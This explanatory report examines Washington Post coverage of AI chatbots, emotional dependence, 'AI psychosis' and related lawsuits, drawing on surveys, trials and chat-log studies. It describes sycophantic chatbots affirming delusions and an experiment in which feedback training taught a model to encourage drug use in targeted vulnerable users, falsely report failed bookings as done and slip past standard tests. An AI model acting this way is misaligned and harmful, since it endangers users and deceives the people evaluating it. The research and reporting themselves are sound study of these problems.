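# The Washington Post's reporting on AI chatbots, mental health and emotional dependence

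## What the coverage consists of and how it was reported

Since March 2023, The Washington Post has reported on people who grow attached to AI chatbots, form false beliefs during long conversations with them, or tell them about suicidal thoughts. The coverage consists of features, court stories, data analyses and columns, mostly from the technology and health desks, rather than a formal series. The chatbots changed a good deal over the three and a half years of coverage.

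The articles cover two kinds of product. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer chatbots designed for people to talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are sold mainly as practical assistants, though many people also talk to them about their lives. The distinction is loose, and companies move between the categories when it suits them. For example, Character.AI tried to present itself as an entertainment company after the first lawsuit against it.

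Both kinds of product use a large language model, an AI system that a company trains on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. When a user types a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far. The model produces a likely next word, or piece of a word, the software adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Companies also train the model to favor the sort of reply that people rate highly.

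How chatbots work accounts for some of what the reporters saw. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again at every step, so a user's mood and opinions influence the next reply. Because people tend to like agreement, extra training based on their preferences can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. Nitasha Tiku, then the Post's tech culture reporter, explained this simply in a radio interview that Chiriguayo and Ta wrote up for KCRW as *Some teens' relationships with chatbots can spiral toward danger*. She said that chatbots are people-pleasers and reflect the text they were trained on, including casual talk from Reddit. Nobody can determine exactly why a chatbot produced a particular line.

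### The stories from 2023 to 2026

The coverage opens with Pranshu Verma's *They fell in love with AI bots. A software update broke their hearts* (March 30, 2023), about Replika users whose chatbots turned cold after the app's owner, Luka, made them less sexual. In August 2024, Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman sorted a random sample of 458 queries from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Willison (2024), a programmer they interviewed, listed the results on his blog, from 21% creative writing and roleplay and 18% homework help down to 7% coding. The analysis was not mainly about harm, but Merrill later used the method again.

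Late in 2024 Tiku reported on the first lawsuits against Character.AI, one from a mother in Florida and one from parents in Texas. In 2025 the focus shifted to ChatGPT. That August Tiku and the health reporter Sabrina Malhi wrote an explainer on "AI psychosis", an informal label (not a diagnosis) for losing touch with reality after intense chatbot use. An Australian site ran it as *Disturbing rise of AI psychosis*. The paper then published two analyses of chat logs. *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*, by Gerrit De Vynck and Merrill, appeared on November 12, and a December piece charted one teenager's use of ChatGPT before his death. The most recent large piece, *'A friend I can trust': How Americans described their relationship with AI* (September 2, 2026), reports a national survey that Elon University ran in collaboration with the paper.

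Some of the coverage isn't about harm. For *AI for therapy*, Wu (2025) talked to therapists who are comfortable with the technology, including a Manhattan therapist who asked ChatGPT to analyze his dream journals.

The Post's opinion pieces are separate from its news reporting, but readers who come across them in reposts can easily confuse the two. The Washington Post's *'I've seen it all'* (2025), an opinion essay of December 22, argues that AI companies build products whose flattery and possessiveness we would call manipulation in a person, and asks whether a chatbot might be answerable for a suicide in the way a therapist can be. A news reporter would have to attribute those claims to a plaintiff or an expert. The work of Geoffrey Fowler, the paper's technology columnist from 2017, fell between news and opinion, because a consumer columnist reports but is also free to judge the product.

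### Five kinds of evidence

The reporters drew on interviews, court complaints, chat logs, data (big collections of chats, and surveys) and their own tests of the products.

The early stories rely on interviews. A Replika user in Fullerton, California, told Verma that the change in his chatbot felt "like a kick in the gut", a reaction no dataset would have revealed. But an interview cannot show how many other users felt the same, and establishing cause is even harder. A Texas mother told Tiku that her 17-year-old son, who is autistic, had lost weight, withdrawn from church and family and grown aggressive over about six months before she found screenshots of his chats. Her account alone cannot establish whether the chatbot made him worse or whether he was already getting worse and went looking for someone to talk to.

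A court complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, in which a family's lawyers set out their version of events. It makes public names, dates and messages that would otherwise stay private, but it is also written to argue the family's case. When The Washington Post published its December 2025 story on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that year, five families had filed wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and a sixth suit concerned a killing. None had reached trial, so no court had yet weighed the families' claims against a full defense.

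Chat logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote because they don't depend on anyone's memory, but whoever shares them can choose the excerpts. In the Raine case, the family's attorneys shared an analysis of Adam's account after the Post asked for it, and the full conversations are not public. An outsider can read the worst exchanges without knowing what the rest of the conversations contain. Logs also don't record what happened away from the screen.

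The families in the teenage cases are mostly plaintiffs, and reporters reached many of them through the same law firms, which are suing the companies. In at least one case, the Post was reporting before the suit was filed. Character.AI told the paper it could not comment on potential litigation over the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old. Finding families through lawyers is not improper, and it is hard to see how else reporters would do it. But law firms take the cases they think they can win, which are usually the ones with the most damning chat logs. Teenagers who used the same apps and came away fine, or only mildly worse, have no lawyer to put them in touch with reporters.

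Data analysis avoids that problem, but the 47,000 conversations came from people who had created a public link to a chat, and De Vynck and Merrill warn that such chats may not reflect how people use ChatGPT overall. The collection is useful for finding habits in the chatbot's language across thousands of users, but it cannot show what happened to any of them. A survey has the advantage of a proper sample, and Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, weighted theirs to match the adult population. However, respondents describe themselves at only one point in time, and a single poll cannot establish whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots.

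The coverage also includes product tests, the staple of a column like Fowler's. A reporter sets up an account, tries a safety feature the company has advertised, and records what happens. This is a very good way to check a specific promise, because anyone can repeat the test and the company can't blame selective quotation by a plaintiff. But the result applies only to the version tested, and an update may make it obsolete within weeks. A reporter posing as a distressed teenager also tends to push the conversation in directions a real teenager might not.

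A large, representative set of conversations, with data on what later happened to the users, would settle most of the open questions. But private chats are stored on the companies' servers, and outsiders see only what users, lawyers or the companies choose to release.

### OpenAI and Jeff Bezos

The Post has a business deal with OpenAI, one of the companies at the center of this coverage. On April 22, 2025, it announced a partnership under which ChatGPT displays summaries, quotes and links to Post articles when they are relevant to a user's question (OpenAI 2025). The announcement is about search and doesn't mention training OpenAI's models on Post journalism. Digiday's *What The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future* pointed out that earlier deals with the publishers Axel Springer and Time explicitly mentioned training. The omission from the announcement doesn't prove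 much about what the Post's contract allows. The Post did not respond to Digiday's requests for comment, and it is unclear how much money it stands to make from the deal.

The August 2025 explainer, the 47,000-chat analysis and the 2026 survey story, which Newsday also ran, all include a bracketed disclosure: "The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI." This is enough to alert readers, but it gives no details of the partnership.

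Separately from the contract, De Vynck and Merrill also relied on OpenAI's models, and on methods the company had described, to sort a sample of 2,000 chats by topic. They could check the results against 500 of the same chats that human reviewers had sorted, and they explain the procedure at the end of the story.

The other tie is through the Post's owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who bought the paper in 2013. Amazon sells its own AI services and is a major investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* discussed the deal alongside Amazon's AI investments and Bezos's changes at the paper, and described it as unsurprising.

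No one has shown that either tie altered the reporting on chatbots and mental health. The documented complaints about Bezos concern other things. Columbia Journalism Review's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026) describes how he pulled the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024 and, in February 2025, told the opinion section to write in defense of "personal liberties and free markets". Ten months later, the paper published the essay that accuses AI companies of building manipulative products and calls for political scrutiny of them. An owner trying to shield the industry would presumably have started by stopping essays like that one. The news pages also kept reporting lawsuits against OpenAI after the partnership began. This is only modestly reassuring, because pressure on a newsroom can also keep stories from being assigned, and the archive would not show those.

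### The layoffs of February 2026

On February 4, 2026, the Post laid off about a third of its staff. Bauder (2026), in *Jeff Bezos' mass layoffs at the Washington Post*, noted that the company would not say how many people it employed, so outsiders had to estimate the number laid off. Estimates of the share cut from the newsroom alone are higher. Tobitt (2026), in *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff*, cites a New York Times count of more than 300 out of about 800 journalists, and Columbia Journalism Review's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) put the loss at nearly half.

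The Post laid off about three-quarters of its 20-person technology team, including most of the San Francisco bureau, according to a widely repeated figure that Tobitt credits to the media newsletter Status. The figure did not come from the Post. Published names confirm part of it. *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026) reports that Tiku was laid off, and Roush posted similar notices for Fowler, the internet reporter Tatum Hunter, and the technology reporters Heather Kelly and Joseph Menn. Washingtonian adds Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon, and Malhi from the health desk. Together, these reports name six technology staff, while Status's figure implies about fifteen. The gap doesn't refute Status, since not everyone who loses a job announces it, but Status is the only source for the exact share.

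The two journalists who wrote the "AI psychosis" explainer and the columnist who tested consumer technology all lost their jobs on the same day. One of the explainer's writers, Tiku, had also interviewed the Texas mother. Executive editor Matt Murray, meanwhile, listed technology and health among the areas the paper would concentrate on.

The coverage continued after the cuts. *The therapist in your pocket* (2026), published in the Post's health section on April 19, dealt with chatbot therapy and its regulation. In June, Rainie and Husser credited three members of the Post's editorial staff, Tom Simonite, Merrill and De Vynck, with helping to create the questionnaire for their May survey. Merrill and De Vynck, who reported the 47,000-chat analysis, were therefore still on the staff and involved with the subject four months after the cuts. Two stories are too few to show whether the later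 work has shifted, as one might expect, from months spent with a single family toward polls and datasets, which a small team can handle.

### How other outlets used the stories

Many people have read this reporting outside the Post, because other newspapers and websites reprint it under syndication or build their own articles on it. When Juliana Peralta's parents sued Character.AI in September 2025, Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* credited the Post with the original report and reused the company statement the Post had obtained, so the two articles are accounts of the same investigation.

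Retelling can also overstate a finding. De Vynck and Merrill counted nearly 17,500 replies in which ChatGPT opened with "yes", "correct" or some variation, almost ten times as many as opened with "no" or "wrong". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* described these as about 17,500 examples of the chatbot reaffirming users' beliefs. Some surely were, but "yes" is also the ordinary way to begin answering a factual question, such as whether a shop opens on Sundays, and a count of opening words doesn't distinguish those answers from flattery.

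## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that is hard to give up or displaces other people. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored it from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it.

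Hours of use are a poor measure of emotional dependence. A programmer may use ChatGPT all day and switch to a competitor tomorrow without missing it. Attachment isn't enough either, since people also grow fond of things that are good for them. Dependence is also different from delusion, which involves a false belief. A person can rely on a chatbot every night while knowing that it is software. Tine Wagner, a homemaker in Germany whom Verma interviewed for the Post's 2023 Replika story, had held a virtual wedding with her Replika chatbot, Aiden, but described AI as "nothing more than a sophisticated word generator."

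T.J. Arriaga, a 40-year-old musician, is a harder case. He was certainly attached to Phaedra, a Replika chatbot he had designed, and perhaps dependent on it. After his divorce he spent late nights talking to it, and he told it about the deaths of his mother and sister. When an update made Phaedra's replies cold, he recognized what he felt as grief. That fits the "hard to give up" half of the definition. But people also grieve for things that were good for them, and nothing in the story indicates that Phaedra had taken the place of friends or family.

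Scott Criqui, a human resources executive in the Kansas City area, uses a chatbot as a coach for career decisions, according to the Post's 2026 survey story, which Newsday reprinted. He gave it a statement of his values and his personality test results. His account involves no romance or grief, but he wondered whether he was isolating himself and said he had to remind himself that he could talk to other humans. His dependence, if he has any, sounds mild, since he noticed the habit and pushed back against it.

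### The Replika update

Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of Replika's owner, Luka, began with a chatbot built from the text messages of her best friend, who had died in 2015. Replika became an app that lets users choose a companion's looks and voice and train it by rating its replies. A subscription of roughly $70 a year bought a more advanced version. Many users said it also allowed deeper romantic and sexual conversations, so they believed they had paid for what Luka was restricting.

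The company scaled back sexual role-play in February 2023, after complaints that the chatbots made aggressive sexual advances, sometimes to people who had shown no interest. That month, Italian authorities barred the app from processing Italian users' data because it lacked an age check and could show children unsuitable material. Kuyda told the Post that the company had started work on the restrictions before the Italian order, and that Replika had used some form of age verification since 2018.

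One serious complaint came from L.C. Kent, a domestic violence survivor in Illinois. He had avoided using his chatbot sexually, but in 2021 it produced threats that reminded him of abusive partners. He stopped using it soon afterwards.

For other users, the update took away something they valued. Wagner said having a sexual outlet had improved her marriage. After the update she found the conversations "sanitized", kept trying for a few days, and then deleted Aiden. Verma reports that many users credited their chatbots with helping them overcome alcoholism, depression and anxiety. These are users' own accounts, and the users might have recovered anyway, but the reports of grief also rest on users' accounts, so it would be odd to ignore the benefits.

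Kuyda had not expected such an intense reaction and called the people affected a "vocal minority". She said Luka was working on a second app for "therapeutic romantic" conversations, planned for April 2023. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* recounts that Luka also restored the sexual features in Replika, but only for legacy users, not new ones.

Two academics in Verma's story thought the problem went beyond one update. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, objected to companies profiting from software with such power over people's love lives, and suggested selling the chatbots as "smart journals" instead of companions. Linnea Laestadius, who studies Replika at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, asked what happens when a private company owns your best friend. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes research by Laestadius and her colleagues, which found that users felt intense loss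 when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

### GPT-5 and the older model

The same thing happened on a larger scale in August 2025, this time with a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm, chatty manner. Users protested on Reddit and elsewhere, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model again on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But free users could not choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still several hundred thousand people.

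OpenAI had some warning from a November 2024 survey of more than 4,000 users, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Both ordinary users and the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how far chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, reports that research on a Reddit community for people with AI partners also found grief over new versions.

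Luka deliberately removed a behavior, while OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an upgrade that, among other improvements, flattered users less. Both companies faced the same dilemma. A company ought to change a chatbot that flatters or frightens people, but the change will hurt the users who are most attached to the old version. Leaving the chatbot unchanged also hurts people, as Kent found. Both companies brought the old version back for some existing customers, which spares them the loss but leaves the most attached people with a product the company had decided to replace. Longer notice and a gradual changeover would give people time to prepare, though it's unclear how much either would soften the loss.

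### Emotional talk in 47,000 conversations

Stories like these don't show how common emotional talk is. For their November 2025 analysis, De Vynck and Merrill downloaded 93,268 shared ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, and kept the roughly 47,000 that were mainly in English. The chats date from June 2024 to August 2025.

About 10% of the chats appeared to involve emotional talk. People described their feelings, asked ChatGPT about its own beliefs or emotions, or called it "babe" or "Nova". The reporters found these chats using a method from Phang and colleagues, in which a language model answers set questions about a conversation, such as whether a message contains a pet name. The category is broad enough to include both a person who asks out of curiosity whether ChatGPT has feelings and one who can't sleep without talking to it. OpenAI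 estimated that a far lower share, 0.15% of users, show signs of emotional reliance in a given week, though this figure counts people rather than chats.

ChatGPT also often agreed with users. It opened replies with "yes" ten times as often as with "no", and the reporters found chats in which its tone shifted to match the user's. When one person asked about American car exports, ChatGPT gave plain statistics. When the same person asked about Ford's part in "the breakdown of America", it attacked the company, and later called the North American Free Trade Agreement "a calculated betrayal disguised as progress". Such sycophancy can reinforce false beliefs, but it may also make a chatbot easier to talk to than a friend who disagrees.

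The Post gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the random sample of 500 chats that human reviewers sorted. The margin is that wide only for a topic that makes up half the chats; for a topic near 10%, it would be about 2.6 points. It covers only the chance that the 500 differ from the 47,000 chats they came from. No margin of error covers the bigger uncertainty, which is how far the 47,000 differ from everything else people type into ChatGPT.

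The collection is skewed because it contains only chats that people shared. People generally have more reason to share a recipe or a new theory of physics that delighted them than an hour-long, tearful conversation about a divorce, which would make the 10% too low. On the other hand, people may share a chat because ChatGPT wrote something strange or touching, and some users probably didn't realize that their links would become public. The Post compared its collection with OpenAI's study of ordinary use and found more abstract discussion, factual lookups and practical tasks in its own. Collecting more shared links would not correct this bias. The public chats also lack usernames, so nobody can follow one person over months.

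OpenAI, which can see all the traffic, told the Post that "self-expression" (which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection) made up 9% of messages in June 2026, more than double the share in August 2024. That is close to the Post's 10%, but the match may be a coincidence because the categories differ and OpenAI counted messages while the Post counted whole chats.

### The Elon University survey

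A survey can reach people who would never share their chats. Between May 18 and 22, 2026, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet, then narrowed them to a sample of 4,031 that resembled the population. It asked whether they had used AI chatbots in the past six months for any of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play or romantic chat. The 1,000 people who qualified answered the full questionnaire, with a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points.

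Newsday's reprint of the Post's September story has no byline, so it is unclear whether the Post journalists who helped Rainie and Husser with the questionnaire also wrote it.

The researchers classed 27% of internet-using adults, and almost 40% of those under 50, as "AI companion users". The Post reported the first figure as 27% of "Americans". Entertainment was the most common qualifying purpose, chosen by 66% of the 1,000 companion users, so a person who once asked Gemini for a funny poem counts as one. Only 20% had turned to AI out of loneliness and 9% for romantic chat.

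Nearly all the striking percentages refer to the 1,000 users, not adults in general. Multiplying them by 27% gives a rough minimum for all internet-using adults, since the survey didn't ask the rest these questions.

| Answer | Share of the 1,000 users | Rough minimum among internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to AI helps when stressed or upset | 51% | 14% |
| Have told AI things they would not tell other people | 39% | 11% |
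| AI at times agrees with them too much | 35% | 9% |
| Consider AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | 24% | 6% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |

The last two rows come closest to dependence as defined here, since one concerns giving up the chatbot and the other concerns displacing people, but they also have the smallest percentages. A much larger share of the users, 59%, preferred to talk with friends and family, and 36% would not miss the personal conversations at all. Even missing a chatbot a lot could reflect a healthy fondness. It may be more telling that 20% had used AI to check whether their AI use was healthy or dependent, which meant consulting the technology they might depend on.

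### Trials and follow-up studies

The shared chats and the survey cannot establish how chatbots affect people. The best way to do that is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of use so that the groups should otherwise be alike.

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a 28-day randomized trial with 981 people. Each participant was asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomized the mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice). They didn't randomize how long people talked, and every group used a chatbot.

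People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, which is the result that best fits the Post's stories. This is only a correlation, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain the drop.

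After adjusting for time spent, the randomized comparisons found that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own topics. Voice users were less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Being assigned to voice also led people to talk for longer, which makes the time-adjusted comparison harder to interpret. The participants averaged about five minutes a day and began with very low dependence (1.45 out of 5 after the first week), so the trial included few people like Arriaga. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of ChatGPT users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and an average can easily hide these users.

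*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger test, because it randomized the chatbot's friendliness itself. The researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern in a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to openly keen on a relationship. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, and another 1,506 had a single conversation.

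People given the relationship-seeking versions felt about six points sadder on average when conversations ended. They also found these versions more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, even as attachment grew. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, but a six-point difference in sadness does not show serious harm to people's social lives.

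The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, but a smaller experiment summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) included one. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial that small could miss a modest effect in either direction. *CoMPASS* cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

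Three or four weeks may be too short. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of that association, which is what Criqui was worried about. But the effects were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. The researchers also measured later chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced time with friends or whether people who already lacked company turned to chatbots. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had come mainly for companionship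 were about as likely to have quit as everyone else.

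## Delusional spirals and the label "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Psychiatrists look for delusions (false beliefs held despite contrary evidence), hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganized thinking. Schizophrenia, drugs, trauma, a fever or lack of sleep can cause it.

"AI psychosis" has no agreed criteria. In the Washington Post explainer *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (August 19, 2025), Tiku and Malhi likened the phrase to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling", slang that spread online for behavior people had begun to notice. Ashleigh Golden, who teaches psychiatry at Stanford, told them that the term was not in any diagnostic manual, though she thought the pattern behind it was real and worrying. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said the field had "a lot of anecdotal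 stories" but too little evidence to understand them.

The reported beliefs vary widely. Some people became convinced they had found hidden truths in physics or mathematics. Others formed religious or messianic ideas, or believed that a chatbot persona loved them or that the chatbot was conscious and at risk of persecution for it. Jon Kole, a psychiatrist and medical director of the meditation app Headspace, said the common element was difficulty telling what is real.

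John Torous, a psychiatrist interviewed by Harvard (2026), complained that people now apply the label "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved, which obscures the patients for whom it may be accurate. The narrower term "delusional spiral" describes a long conversation in which a chatbot repeatedly confirms and enlarges a user's false belief, whether or not the user is ill.

### How a spiral could form

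Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether his idea about prime numbers is new. A sycophantic model praises the idea and suggests a grander version, so he asks a bolder question. The earlier praise is still part of the conversation and shapes the next reply. By midnight he believes he has a theory that breaks all encryption. Over the following weeks he sleeps less and sees less of the people who would tell him it is nonsense. David Cooper, who runs the nonprofit Therapists in Tech, told the Post that conversations with real people can act as a circuit breaker for delusional thinking.

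Some evidence suggests that the conversation itself can lead a model to affirm delusions. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and two Chinese models with simulated users. The models correctly criticized a delusional claim when they received it alone, but affirmed the same claim in a long chat. Instructing them to be honest produced some pushback, but it faded within a few turns. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but did not test that explanation. The experiments were also small.

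The Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), published a few months before the explainer, looked at where chatbots' agreeableness comes from. The story opens with an experimental AI therapist advising Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, to take methamphetamine to get through his week.

Pedro comes from an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising. They tried this with therapy-style talk, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging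 drug use and theft, agreeing with extreme political opinions, and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then had most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. As few as 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else reasonable answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed this behavior.

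The cue given to the model was fairly blatant, and the experiment dealt with bad habits and political opinions, not delusions. Still, nobody told the model to single anyone out. OpenAI used versions of the same training method, including training on users' thumbs-up ratings, in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in spring 2025. The company said the update had ended up "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Micah Carroll, one of the lead researchers, told the Post that if a chatbot went wrong with only a few vulnerable users, nobody outside the company could detect it.

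### Cause, trigger or symptom

Blaming a chatbot for someone's psychosis assumes that the chatbot affirmed the delusion, that the affirmation strengthened the belief, that heavy use came before the illness, and that the person would otherwise have stayed well. The evidence for the later assumptions is weaker than for the earlier ones.

Chat logs are good evidence that chatbots affirm delusions. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas obtained nearly 400,000 messages from the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that the chatbots were often highly sycophantic and readily made grandiose claims about the users. Most of the people who went through delusional spirals believed that their chatbot was sentient and formed strong bonds with it.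 But the logs can't show how often chatbots talk people out of strange ideas, because the team studied only people who reported harm.

It is harder to say whether the affirmation strengthens the belief. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, quotes one of the team's papers, which compares the chatbot to a "flywheel" that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned of the problem in 2023, told Neuroscience News that chatbots appear to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions and paranoia. But a person with a growing delusion may steer any conversation toward agreement, and researchers cannot tell from a chat log how firmly that person would have held the belief without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports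 can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

It is also unclear whether heavy chatbot use contributes to psychosis or is an early symptom of it. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, calls this "chicken and egg" in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night. UCSF and Stanford plan to study patients' chat logs, whose dates could help establish whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first.

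Keith Sakata, also of UCSF, gave the Post the best-known clinical evidence. By August 2025, he had admitted a dozen people to the hospital that year for psychosis after they had spent excessive time with AI. Most told him about their AI use and showed him their chats. In the other cases, relatives said the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. This evidence is stronger than rumor because a psychiatrist examined the patients and saw transcripts, but it has no comparison group. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, so a busy hospital would admit some heavy users even if chatbots did not contribute to psychosis. Sakata has also said that some of the patients had recently lost a job, used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder.

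Similar complications appear in *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first published case reports of new-onset psychosis associated with AI. PsyPost noted that the patient was taking prescription stimulants, had slept very little and already had a mood disorder. Medication helped, and after a second, brief hospital stay, she planned to use AI only for professional tasks.

Kevin Caridad, a psychotherapist who has advised companies developing AI for behavioral health, told the Post that AI probably doesn't give people new conditions but can be the "snowflake that destabilizes the avalanche". Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at the University of Michigan, similarly says in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often follows a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability.

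Caridad's view, which people sometimes treat as a defense of the chatbots, is only a partial one, because a trigger is a kind of cause and a vulnerable person who never meets one may stay well for life. The view does rule out the idea that a chatbot could do this to anyone, but Joseph Pierre, another UCSF psychiatrist, says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that trouble can arise in people with no earlier psychological problems, although such cases are rare.

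*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* used a larger sample, drawn from hospital records. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched behavioral health notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters read the notes and separated harmless use, such as looking up recipes, from use that had worsened psychosis. They put delusions about AI in people with no recorded chatbot use in a separate category.

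Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in only a small fraction of patients. Of those patients, 61% were in their first episode. Chatbots may help to start the illness, or the figure may reflect age, since first episodes tend to occur in young adults, who use chatbots a lot. Raters relied on clinicians' notes to judge whether a chatbot had made a patient worse, so the study describes suspected cases and doesn't test whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

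### Two lawsuits over deaths

Families have made the causal argument in lawsuits. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in 2025, sued Google in 2026. According to the Post's survey story in Newsday, he alleges that his son developed a romantic relationship with Gemini and that the chatbot suggested the two could be together if his son ended his life.

In December 2025, a woman's estate sued OpenAI after her son, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed her and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions and turned them against her. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the chatbot repeatedly validated his paranoid beliefs. His mother wasn't part of the conversations, so warnings shown to users could not have protected her.

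These are the plaintiffs' accounts. OpenAI and Google have denied responsibility in court filings, and both say updates make their chatbots less likely to respond inappropriately. Even if the quoted messages are genuine, the families still have to connect them to what the men did. Torous's warning that press reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia, applies here too.

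### How common it is

Tiku and Malhi asked whether this was a widespread problem and answered "Not yet", since nobody had collected definitive data. They cited Anthropic's finding that only 3% of conversations with Claude were emotional or therapeutic. That figure offers limited reassurance because many spirals don't begin as emotional conversations. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals, after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. People choose to submit their stories, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common spirals are either.

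Two months after the explainer, OpenAI, the company with the most data, estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people per week |
|---|---|---|---|
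| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had clinicians review them, and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The company also warned about false alarms, which matter a great deal when the problem is rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users, there would be about five false alarms per 10,000 people, and the estimate for psychosis or mania is only seven per 10,000. The detector will also miss people whose delusions read like ordinary physics questions.

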